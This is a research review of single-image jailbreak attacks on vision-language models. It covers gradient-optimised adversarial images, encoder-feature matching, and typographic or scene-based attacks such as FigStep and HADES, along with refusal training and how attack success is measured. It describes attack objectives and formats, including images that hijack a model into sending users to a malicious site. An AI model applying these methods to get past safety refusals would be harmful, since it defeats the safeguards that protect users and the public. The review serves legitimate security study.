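# Single-image jailbreak attacks on vision-language models and how frontier models came to resist them

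## How vision-language models read images and learn to refuse

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. From 2023 on, researchers showed that a single crafted image could jailbreak a VLM.

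Older single-image attacks often succeeded in 2023 and 2024 but mostly fail on the strongest models of 2026. The cause is not settled. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, Rashid and Dasu (2026) credit preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The attacks may also fail because an image built on one model doesn't work on another, or because some companies now run filters in front of their models.

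### The path of an image

When someone photographs a bus timetable and asks a VLM when the next bus leaves, the photograph first goes to the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a sequence of feature vectors (lists of numbers). Most encoders are Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer, the architecture behind language models, directly to a sequence of image patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues showed that this works well in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020).

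Cutting an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, in the notation of the survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023). *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives 224 × 224 pixels as a typical image size for the original Vision Transformer and 16 × 16 as a typical patch size. That makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch's 768 numbers into a vector, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position in the image. Attention, the operation by which a transformer lets the elements of a sequence draw on one another, then mixes information across the patches. The vector for a patch that holds half a digit of the timetable can then reflect the whole digit.

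The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors of a different length and meaning, one for each word or piece of a word (a token). The projector converts the image vectors into that form. In LLaVA, an early open VLM that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector is a single trainable matrix W. It multiplies the encoder's features Z to give H = W·Z, which has the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. Later models often use a small neural network instead. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which the projector processes each patch separately and the language model receives the projected patches joined to the question's vectors, as if the patches were tokens too.

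The language model gets a row of vectors that came from pixels, followed by a row that came from typed words, and it produces its answer from both. Neither a person nor any part of the model writes out the timetable as text. A patch can contribute a vector that matches none of the fixed vocabulary vectors that typed words are limited to.

Newer designs are somewhat more complex, but the order of processing stays the same. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each block of 2 × 2 features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Rashid and Dasu traced the order of processing in several open models, including Qwen3-VL and Meta's Llama-4-Scout, and point out that the projector passes on harmful features as faithfully as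 harmless ones. The language model is the first part to combine image and text, so if the harm lies in the combination (such as an innocuous question about a picture of something dangerous), it is the first part that could respond with a refusal.

### The stages of training

Developers usually build a VLM by training an existing vision encoder and an existing language model to work together. LLaVA is a simple example. According to the tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), its developers first trained only the projection matrix, using only image captioning. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on instructions about images paired with example answers. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) treats this two-stage scheme as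 the usual one and adds that both stages have the same objective of raising the probability of the text in the training data. Neither stage trains the model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

Current models go through much more training. The Qwen Team pre-trained Qwen3-VL in four stages: the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly a trillion, then on another trillion with longer inputs, and finally on 100 billion with very long ones. Next came SFT on about 1.2 million examples, a third of which contained only text. The team then trained the model on the outputs of stronger models, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes good ones more likely.

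Rashid and Dasu describe the general order similarly. Pre-training gives the model its competence in language and vision, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to carry out tasks. Preference optimisation then aligns its answers with human preferences, safety policies and the law. Its main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers tend to alternate between SFT and preference optimisation several times, so calling preference optimisation the "last stage" is a simplification.

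Rashid and Dasu say that the model learns to refuse during preference optimisation. This is plausible, because a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request make a natural pair to train on. But developers can also teach refusals during SFT by including some among the example answers. A model may also carry over refusals from the language model inside it, which often had safety training before developers attached an encoder.

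It is hard to tell from public documents which part of training taught Qwen3-VL to refuse. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists "preference alignment" as a goal of the reinforcement learning, but defines it as helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style. It mentions harm only when describing how the team filtered data, removing harmful web documents and question-answer pairs that might lead to harmful content. It describes no training step for teaching refusals. Yet the model refuses most single-image attacks in Rashid and Dasu's tests. Perhaps the team did safety training that it did not report, or perhaps the refusals come from the Qwen3 language model on which it built. The order of the training stages cannot by itself establish that preference optimisation on images produced the resistance, because Qwen3-VL had a preference stage that LLaVA lacked and also had some two trillion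 more tokens of joint training on images and text.

### What counts as a jailbreak

An informal definition leaves room for argument about borderline answers, so a formal one helps. Rashid and Dasu start from a model that receives a visual input X and a text query q, and that samples its answer y at random from a distribution depending on both. Behind the input stands a harmful intent, here written h. The intent is separate from the query because the typed words may be quite harmless, with the harmful part in the image. A jailbreak method crafts X and q so as to make the following probability as large as possible:

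Pr [ Ref(y) = 0 and J(y, h) ≥ τ ]

Ref(y) equals 1 if the answer declines or deflects the request and 0 otherwise. J is a judge that scores from 0 to 1 how well the answer satisfies the harmful intent, and τ is the threshold for success. The score excludes cases where the model misreads the image and talks about something else, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

Rashid and Dasu also allow for a filter that screens or alters the input before the model receives it. The probability then describes the model and the filter together. An attack fails whether the filter blocks the image or the model refuses, but only a refusal reflects how the developers trained the model, so readers can't tell from the probability alone whether training or the filter stopped the attack.

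The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual estimate of this probability: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The name is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR counts the goals an attacker reaches, not the attempts that succeed. The difference becomes large once the attacker may try more than once. Under best-of-k scoring, an attack succeeds on a request if any of k attempts does. If a single attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

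1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the probability that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 0.98. The number of attempts, k = 392, comes from a published comparison. How safe the model appears therefore depends on whether success is measured per attempt or across all 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a text-only model, 160 unmodified requests from an earlier evaluation and sampled 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in the earlier evaluation, which used one answer per request. Both figures overstate the attacker's success, because many of the supposedly harmful requests were for things like tips on using dating apps. Rashid and Dasu sample one answer per request, so their figures are not comparable with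 best-of-k results. Best-of-k is a reasonable measure because a determined attacker can try many times, as long as both sides of a comparison use the same k.

### How far to trust the judge

When a study produces thousands of answers, another language model usually judges whether each one is harmful. Rashid and Dasu gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the image, the query and the answer, and told it to mark an answer unsafe only if it meaningfully served the harmful intent, and to count vague or general information as safe. Three people then labelled 375 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with their majority in 344 cases (91.7%). It wrongly flagged 12 of the 135 answers that people considered safe, and missed 19 of the 240 that they considered harmful.

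That is a good result, but low success rates are still harder to interpret than high ones. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as the judge's true-positive rate times the real success rate, plus its false-positive rate times the real failure rate. With Rashid and Dasu's error rates, an attack that never worked would still show an ASR of about 9%, and one that worked 5% of the time would show about 13%. Those error rates come from a sample in which people judged 64% of the answers harmful, and they may well be lower for a model that refuses flatly, because flat refusals are easy to recognise. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two resistant models probably means little.

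Other judges do worse. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared several with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three general-purpose language models mostly raised fewer false alarms, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. The same answers can therefore yield a high ASR or one close to zero, depending on the judge. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases across the judges.

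Repeated attempts also compound judge errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that an attack which generates many answers will eventually produce a harmless one that the judge mistakes for a harmful one, which counts as a success under best-of-k scoring. Its human labellers also used a different standard from Rashid and Dasu. They counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, and did not ask whether the instructions would work. Some of the fall in reported success rates since 2023 could therefore come from changes in how researchers score attacks, and comparisons that hold the judge and the number of attempts fixed deserve much more weight than comparisons across papers.

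### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the probability of a given answer. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Rashid and Dasu also recognise a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial information about the model. Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose developer publishes the weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-VL. Outsiders have only black-box access to GPT or Gemini.

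Attackers can build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one. An attack transfers when it works on models other than the one it was built on. Transfer is easily confused with universality, which means that a single image works with many different harmful requests. An image can be universal on the model it was built on and have no effect on any other.

When an image made on LLaVA fails against GPT, GPT may have recognised the harm and refused, or the image may have had no particular effect on a different encoder and language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is low in both cases, but only a refusal would be evidence that safety training worked.

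### Two families of single-image attack

A single-image attack pairs one intact image with a text prompt. Rashid and Dasu call such an image "holistic" to distinguish it from harmful content spread over several images. They catalogue 21 earlier jailbreak methods for VLMs, 18 of which use a single image.

Most of these attacks fall into two families. In one, the attacker adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the model's answer changes. The resulting optimised image may look to a person like an ordinary photograph or like noise. Thirteen of the 21 methods work this way, though they differ in what they optimise for and whether they also adjust the text. The other family uses images with readable harmful content, either typographic images that show the harmful request as written text or pictures of a harmful object or scene. One method in the catalogue, HADES, combines typography with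 an optimised image. Making an optimised image requires gradients from the target model or a stand-in, while images with readable content need no gradients because they rely on the target's ordinary ability to read and recognise things.

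## Images optimised against the model

An attacker optimises an image by choosing some harmful text and changing the pixels of a photograph or random noise until the model is likely to produce that text. The model's weights stay frozen, unlike in training, which changes the weights and keeps the examples fixed. Researchers had optimised images this way for about ten years before anyone tried it on VLMs, mainly to make image classifiers mistake one object for another. VLMs give an attacker far more possible targets because they can produce almost any text, not just a wrong label.

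### The objective

Suppose x is the starting image, δ the change to it, q the text that goes with it, and y₁ to yₘ the harmful answers that the attacker has chosen as targets. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

L(δ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x + δ, q), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here p is the probability that the frozen model assigns to an answer. L is the negative log-likelihood of the targets, which falls as they become more likely. The bound ε limits how far each pixel value may move, so that the image still looks like the original. A user who wants to jailbreak a model doesn't need to disguise the image, so they can drop the bound and use any valid pixel values. The bound matters more when the attacker wants somebody else to upload the image without noticing anything odd.

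Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) used this objective with q left empty in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They compared it to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen model to a new task by optimising its input. In the attack, the task is harmful behaviour and the target answers serve as a handful of examples of it.

A model produces an answer one token at a time, so log p(y) is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. During optimisation, the attacker feeds in the target's earlier tokens as if the model had written them and measures how likely each next token is. This technique, called teacher forcing, gives the loss for a whole answer in one pass through the model. The target can be short. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that begins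 its answer with something harmful tends to continue that way, so they optimised only for the opening.

The usual method for finding δ is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues had popularised for attacks on image classifiers. The attacker computes the gradient of L, which shows for each pixel value whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then changes every value by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If this takes a value past the bound, the attacker moves it back to the bound (this is the projection). The process then repeats with a new gradient.

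### Why tiny changes add up

A linear score shows how changes that are individually negligible can have a large effect together. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the score be a weighted sum of these values, with weights that average 0.001 in absolute value. Moving one value by 0.05 shifts the score by only about 0.00005. But if every value moves by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the score, the total shift is

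150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 7.5

If the score were the log-odds of complying rather than refusing, a shift of 7.5 would multiply the odds by about 1,800, turning odds of 1 to 1,000 into nearly 2 to 1 in favour of complying. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing, so the attacker needs the gradient. The increases and decreases from noise mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.02.

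A VLM is not linear, so the gradient approximates it well only close to the current image. The attacker therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but can change text only by whole tokens. The gradient predicts the effect of replacing a token only roughly, so text attacks have to try many replacements. Images also offer more options. Qi and colleagues worked with MiniGPT-4, an open VLM (despite its name, not an OpenAI model) that turns a 224 × 224 image into 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, compared with 10^128 combinations of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Both numbers are too large to search exhaustively, so the ability to follow a gradient probably matters more than the difference between them.

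### One image, many kinds of harm

Qi and colleagues optimised their images on only 66 derogatory sentences, directed at one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each instruction from MiniGPT-4, and checked by hand whether the answers did what the instruction asked. For comparison, they optimised a text of equivalent length on the same sentences. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with no bound on the pixels of the optimised image.

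| Kind of instruction | Harmless photograph | Optimised image | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The rows on disinformation and on violence and crime are surprising because the 66 sentences were insults, yet the image also made the model more willing to help with crimes that none of them mentioned. This fits the comparison with prompt tuning, since the model seems to have generalised from a few examples of harmful text to broader harmful behaviour.

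The first column shows that MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to about half of the instructions on violence and crime when the image was a harmless photograph of a panda. Its refusals were weak even without an attack, and an attack on a model that refuses reliably would have to overcome many more of them.

Qi and colleagues also ran an automated test on three models, using 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored the output. Attacks built on each model raised that model's share of toxic continuations from 34.8% to 67.2% for MiniGPT-4, from 34.2% to 61.3% for InstructBLIP, and from 9.2% to 52.3% for a version of LLaVA. The test measures a tendency to continue unpleasant text, which is related to jailbreaking but not the same.

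These figures depend on the starting image and the choice of prompts. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) repeated the attack from 50 computer-generated faces in each of four groups (young, old, male and female), using 50 of the toxic prompts. The average success rate was 42.5% on MiniGPT-4, 50.0% on InstructBLIP and 58.4% on LLaVA. Qi and colleagues had measured 53.6% on MiniGPT-4 under the same pixel bound. The attack works from many starting images, but a success rate measured from one panda image may be off by about ten points.

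### What the early studies counted as success

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked three open VLMs, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, by making small changes to random images. In every case, the model produced the toxic text they had chosen. LLaVA needed the smallest changes. Carlini and colleagues call it ten times as vulnerable as the others, though the average distortions they report differ only by a factor of roughly three to five.

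Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output contained a particular toxic word. They deliberately chose a simple test because they wanted to find out whether an attacker could control the output at all. The test is much weaker than this report's definition of a jailbreak, which requires the answer to serve a harmful request. In their text-only experiments, one model swore at the user as intended and then said that it was joking. Some of their other examples are closer to a real jailbreak. One model refused to explain how to get away with murder, then complied when they added an optimised image. Its advice was poor, which they attributed to the model's limited ability.

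Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) found in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* that images optimised on derogatory sentences make a model's output more toxic but also make the model worse at following instructions. In one of their examples, a model asked for a computer virus produced a rant about humans as carriers of disease. A toxicity classifier would count that as a success, although the answer would be useless to someone who wanted a virus. Qi and colleagues' manual check of the responses to their 40 instructions should have excluded such answers, so those results are better evidence of jailbreaking than the results from their 1,225 prompts.

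### Images that work like instructions

Attackers can also optimise images for targets other than harmful answers. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) optimised images to produce several kinds of behaviour in a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They summed the loss over a large set of user inputs so that each image would also work with inputs it had not been optimised on.

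Bailey and colleagues optimised images to control the model's output. One image made the model answer every unrelated question in the test set with the same sentence, which directed the user to a malicious website. Another made it copy the user's input into a command to send an email, in up to 100% of cases. A third made it behave as if a text prompt had told it that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome. To make this third image, they recorded the model's output probabilities with that prompt in place, then optimised the image to produce the same probabilities without the prompt. When they set no limit on how much the pixels could change, the model gave answers consistent with the move to 85% of 20 test questions, such as naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower.

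The jailbreak images were optimised on requests from AdvBench, a public set of about 520 harmful instructions, to make the model start its answer by agreeing. They were tested on 100 other requests, and the answers were judged by hand. An unmodified photograph succeeded 4% of the time. The optimised images succeeded 8% and 10% of the time under the two tightest bounds, 76% under a slightly looser one, and between 90% and 92% under the next three.

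With no limit on changes to the image, the success rate fell to 64%. More freedom for the attacker should not make an attack worse, and Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting. The images became so good at producing the agreeable opening that the model often gave it and then failed to answer the question. The optimisation objective rewards the target text even when the answer the attacker wants doesn't follow.

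The variety of these attacks helps narrow down what later made models resistant, because some of them, such as an image that makes a model send users to a website, don't involve a request the model should have refused. The weakness seems to be neural networks' general sensitivity to optimised inputs, which teaching a model to refuse harmful requests would not obviously remove. Progress on this general problem has been slow. Bailey and colleagues cite CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, on which the best classifiers' accuracy under a standard attack rose only from 65.9% in October 2020 to 70.7% in August 2023.

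The optimised pattern can be easy to disrupt. When Qi and colleagues added noise to their images and then cleaned them up with an image-generating model, MiniGPT-4's toxicity fell to about the same level as with a harmless photograph. A patch that Bailey and colleagues optimised to work anywhere in an image was more robust. It developed recognisable letters and objects, and it still worked after heavy noise and compression.

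### How much stronger images were than text

In 2023, vision-language models were easier to attack through images than through text. Qi and colleagues' text attack took about 12 times as much computation as their image attack and still ended with a higher loss than even their most tightly bounded image. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, and neither made it produce toxic output more than 8% of the time.

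The text attacks were too weak for their failure against Vicuna to be much evidence that it was robust. Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on GPT-2, an older and easier target, using cases where they already knew from brute-force search that a successful input existed. The better of the two attacks found one in 11% of cases and the other in 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, the better one failed in more than two thirds of cases. Similarly, the low success rates of older attacks on current models may reflect weak attacks rather than robust models.

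They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and the gap between text and image attacks soon narrowed. Bailey and colleagues also tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a text attack published in mid-2023, against the Llama-based LLaVA. It jailbroke the model on 82% of requests, below their best images but above their image with no bound. Images worked much better for the other behaviours. GCG produced the exact target sentence only 13.5% of the time and never succeeded with the email command. For jailbreaks, some of the advantage of images came from the immaturity of text attacks.

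### Matching the encoder's output

All the attacks so far need gradients through the whole VLM. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, found a way to do without the language model. The attacker picks a target t, such as a picture of a forbidden object, and adjusts a harmless-looking image until the vision encoder E gives it nearly the same features:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖₂

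The language model receives only the encoder's output, so it processes the harmless-looking image much as it would process the target. The attacker pairs the image with a vague typed request about whatever it shows. The text alone contains nothing to refuse, and the model fills in the harmful subject from the image.

Shayegani and colleagues tried four kinds of target in eight categories of prohibited content, repeated each combination of image and request 25 times, and had three people judge the answers. These were the average success rates:

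| Target that the image imitates | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features of harmful words, from the text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of harmful words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of a harmful object or scene | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The failure in the top row relates to how CLIP, the encoder in these models, arranges its features. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training brings matching pairs closer together, but image and text features still occupy separate regions. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image pushed towards the text region ends up unlike any real image, and that the language model cannot interpret it.

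The paper warns against taking LLaMA-Adapter V2's results in the table as evidence that it is safer. The model is worse at understanding images, and it can't help with something it doesn't recognise.

Here the optimisation hides the harmful target picture from people and from filters that don't use the same encoder. If the altered image and the target look the same to the language model, showing it the target openly should work about as well. The jailbreak is possible because the model will answer a vague question about a harmful picture, so the attack should stop working on a model that recognises such pictures and refuses to help with them, even if that model remains sensitive to optimised pixels.

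The attack also requires a copy of the image encoder that the target model uses. In 2023 this was easy to get for many open VLMs, which used a public version of CLIP unchanged. If a company trains its own encoder and keeps it private, the attacker can't compute the features that the image has to match.

### Optimising image and text together

Wang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of two earlier kinds of attack, which failed in opposite ways. Images optimised on hateful sentences made the model produce hateful text that ignored the request. With images optimised for an agreeable opening, the model agreed to write a message encouraging self-harm but then wrote one urging the reader to seek help.

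The attack has two stages. The first optimises an image, with no accompanying text, on the same 66 derogatory sentences that Qi and colleagues used. The second appends a string of tokens to the request and adjusts the image and string together, so that the model becomes more likely to agree to a range of harmful requests. A single backward pass through the model gives gradients for both. Projected gradient descent updates the pixels, while GCG uses the gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. The resulting pair is meant to work with any harmful request.

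Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 96% on MiniGPT-4. That is higher than the jailbreak rates that Qi and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues measured, but the studies used different requests or models, and MiniGPT-4 was already an easy target. *Align is not Enough* (2025) also alternates between optimising an image and a text suffix, as Wang and colleagues did, and adds a strategy for making the pair work on other models.

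### The models under attack

These results come from a small group of open research models built mainly to understand images. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the layers connecting the image encoder to Vicuna, using captioned images and a smaller set of instructions about images. The InstructBLIP team rewrote 26 public datasets as instructions. LLaVA was trained on captions and example answers. None of the three teams reports training on examples of refusing a harmful image.

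Any tendency the models had to refuse came from the language models inside them, which had been trained to refuse using only text. Vicuna learnt by imitating ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Llama 2 Chat had much more safety training, including several rounds of RLHF on prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

Adding vision may also have weakened these refusals. Bailey and colleagues suspect this because their model answered 4% of harmful requests even with an ordinary photograph. Li and colleagues tested it more directly by running the same text attacks on each VLM, with an image of pure noise, and on the language model it was built from. The success rate barely changed for MiniGPT-4, but rose by 8.4 percentage points for LLaVA and by 55.9 for InstructBLIP. LLaVA's training altered the language model itself and MiniGPT-4's did not,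 which would explain the difference between those two. It doesn't explain the rise for InstructBLIP, whose language model was also left unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is the module connecting InstructBLIP's image encoder to its language model, which reads the typed instruction as well as the image, but they did not test this explanation.

The Llama-based LLaVA is the closest these early studies come to a test of preference optimisation. Without an attack, it produced toxic continuations about a quarter as often as the two Vicuna-based models. Under attack, its rate rose to 52.3%, which was still the lowest of the three but also the largest increase. Carlini and colleagues also tested a version of MiniGPT-4 labelled "RLHF", and the attack succeeded in every case with image changes about as small as those the ordinary version needed. Preference optimisation on text evidently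 made models better behaved in normal use without protecting them from an attacker who had their gradients. These experiments could not show whether including images in that training would have helped, because none of the models is known to have been trained that way.

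## Images that show the harmful request as text or as a scene

Attackers can also put the harmful part of a request in an image, as readable text or a harmful scene, instead of in the typed prompt. The typed prompt then asks the model to act on what the image shows. Attackers need only a text editor or an image generator to make such an image.

### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known attack with typographic images. The attacker rewords a prohibited question as the heading of a list, puts the heading and some empty list items into an image, and types a neutral request to fill in the items. Gong and colleagues reasoned that VLMs can read and follow text in an image, and that safeguards built for typed text would not apply to it. They also expected a model to engage more fully with the task when asked to complete a list step by step.

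Their test set, SafeBench, has 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. Seven topics are plainly harmful, such as illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and the other three concern expert advice. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team reviewed them. The team judged the models' answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer.

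| Model | Language model inside | ASR, typed question | ASR, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The largest increase, on CogVLM, is poor evidence that the attack got past a safeguard, because CogVLM handled questions without an image badly and often replied that the image didn't contain the information. The clearest evidence comes from MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat, whose language model had been through RLHF. On the seven plainly harmful topics, its ASR rose from 5% for typed questions to 77% with images. On the three advice topics, it was already 67% for typed questions and rose to 96%.

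Repeated attempts account for part of these figures. On a subset of 50 questions, a single attempt succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 13B and about 60% of the time on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat and on CogVLM. If every question had the same 60% chance at each attempt, the success rate after five attempts would be 99%. The actual rates were 90% on MiniGPT-4 and 82% on CogVLM, so the attack must fail repeatedly on some questions. The figures also depend on the judge, as an automated one gave success rates 18 to 20 points lower than the human reviewers did.

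### Which parts of FigStep matter

Gong and colleagues used the same 50 questions and three models to test the parts of the attack separately:

| What the model receives | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Typed list heading and empty items | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Typed list and typed request to fill it in | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Image of the list, nothing typed | 4% | 34% | 0% |
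| Image of the question, typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Image of the list, typed request to fill it in (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The third and last rows contain essentially the same words. Moving the list into an image raised the attack success rate from 60% to 92% on LLaVA and from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4, which is good evidence that these models treated text in images differently from typed text.

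But putting a harmful question in an image was not enough. LLaVA gave a prohibited answer to 32% of the questions when they were typed and to none when an image showed the question and the prompt asked for an answer. Gong and colleagues think models refuse more readily when asked to answer a question than when asked to complete a list. If they are right, some of LLaVA's learnt tendency to refuse carried over to images in 2023, and FigStep needed the list format to get around it. Alternatively, LLaVA may have misunderstood the task.

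The attack had less effect on OpenAI's models. On the 50 questions, it raised the ASR from 18% to 34% for GPT-4V, which had a text-recognition tool to check images, and from 28% to 48% for GPT-4o. A multi-image version of the attack, with the text split between the images, raised these rates to 70% and 62%.

### Written words compared with pictures

FigStep's images contain only text. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared images of text with pictures of something harmful. They had GPT-4 write questions in 13 scenarios, kept 1,680 of them, and identified the key phrase in each. They made three images for every question: the phrase as written text, a picture generated from the phrase, and both together. The typed question then referred to the phrase only as something in the image. This gave 5,040 image-text pairs.

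The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Liu and colleagues' average covers all 13 scenarios. The right-hand column averages their figures for eight scenarios, leaving out those on politics and on legal, financial and health advice.

| Input | All 13 scenarios | Eight plainly harmful scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question, no image | 41.0% | 11.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 16.1% |
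| Written key phrase | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Both | 72.1% | 55.6% |

In the five scenarios on politics and advice, 79% to 95% of the model's answers to typed questions already counted as unsafe. An answer to a health question counted as unsafe unless the model said it wasn't qualified and warned of the risks, so a high ASR there may reflect little more than missing disclaimers. Without these five scenarios, the written phrase appears to have a larger effect, with an ASR 44 percentage points higher than that of the typed question.

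The generated picture added about five points on its own and almost nothing on top of the written phrase. This seems to conflict with the results of Shayegani and colleagues, whose images worked equally well on LLaVA whether they imitated a harmful object or harmful words. The choice of pictures probably explains some of the difference. Liu and colleagues generated theirs automatically. Phrases about fraud or economic harm are hard to draw, and a model can't recover the harmful request if it can't tell what the picture stands for.

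Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models and warned that several with low ASRs weren't safe. Some misread the text, and others described the image when they should have refused. To catch such cases, the researchers also measured a refusal rate, the share of answers that begin by declining the request. No model combined a low ASR with a high refusal rate. IDEFICS, for example, avoided harmful answers largely by producing irrelevant ones.

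A short typed instruction to refuse harmful questions cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's ASR from 77% to 16% on a smaller version of the test set. The model could evidently recognise many of these requests as harmful once told to look for harm. A similar instruction was much less effective against FigStep, lowering the ASR from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, and leaving LLaVA-1.5 13B at 92%.

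### Adding a harmful scene and an optimised image

In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues described HADES, an attack that combines written text, a harmful picture and an optimised image. They wrote 750 instructions about violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse, each with one harmful keyword or phrase.

HADES shows the keyword as text in the image and replaces it in the typed instruction with a reference to the image. It then adds a generated picture of a related scene. To make this picture more harmful, one model describes it, another scores the description for harmfulness, and an attacker model rewrites the image generator's prompt over several rounds. Finally, HADES places an optimised image on top, which makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Li and colleagues measured the ASR after each addition:

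| Version of the attack | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA with Llama 2 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the image and in the typed text | 65.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% | 1.7% |
| Keyword only in the image | 58.1% | 37.6% | 51.3% | 3.2% |
| With a harmful picture | 78.5% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| With an optimised image as well | 90.3% | 82.5% | not tested | not tested |

Removing the keyword from the typed text raised the attack success rate on every model in the table except LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 sometimes misread the image, and that hiding the keyword could help little because the model was already poor at refusing typed requests.

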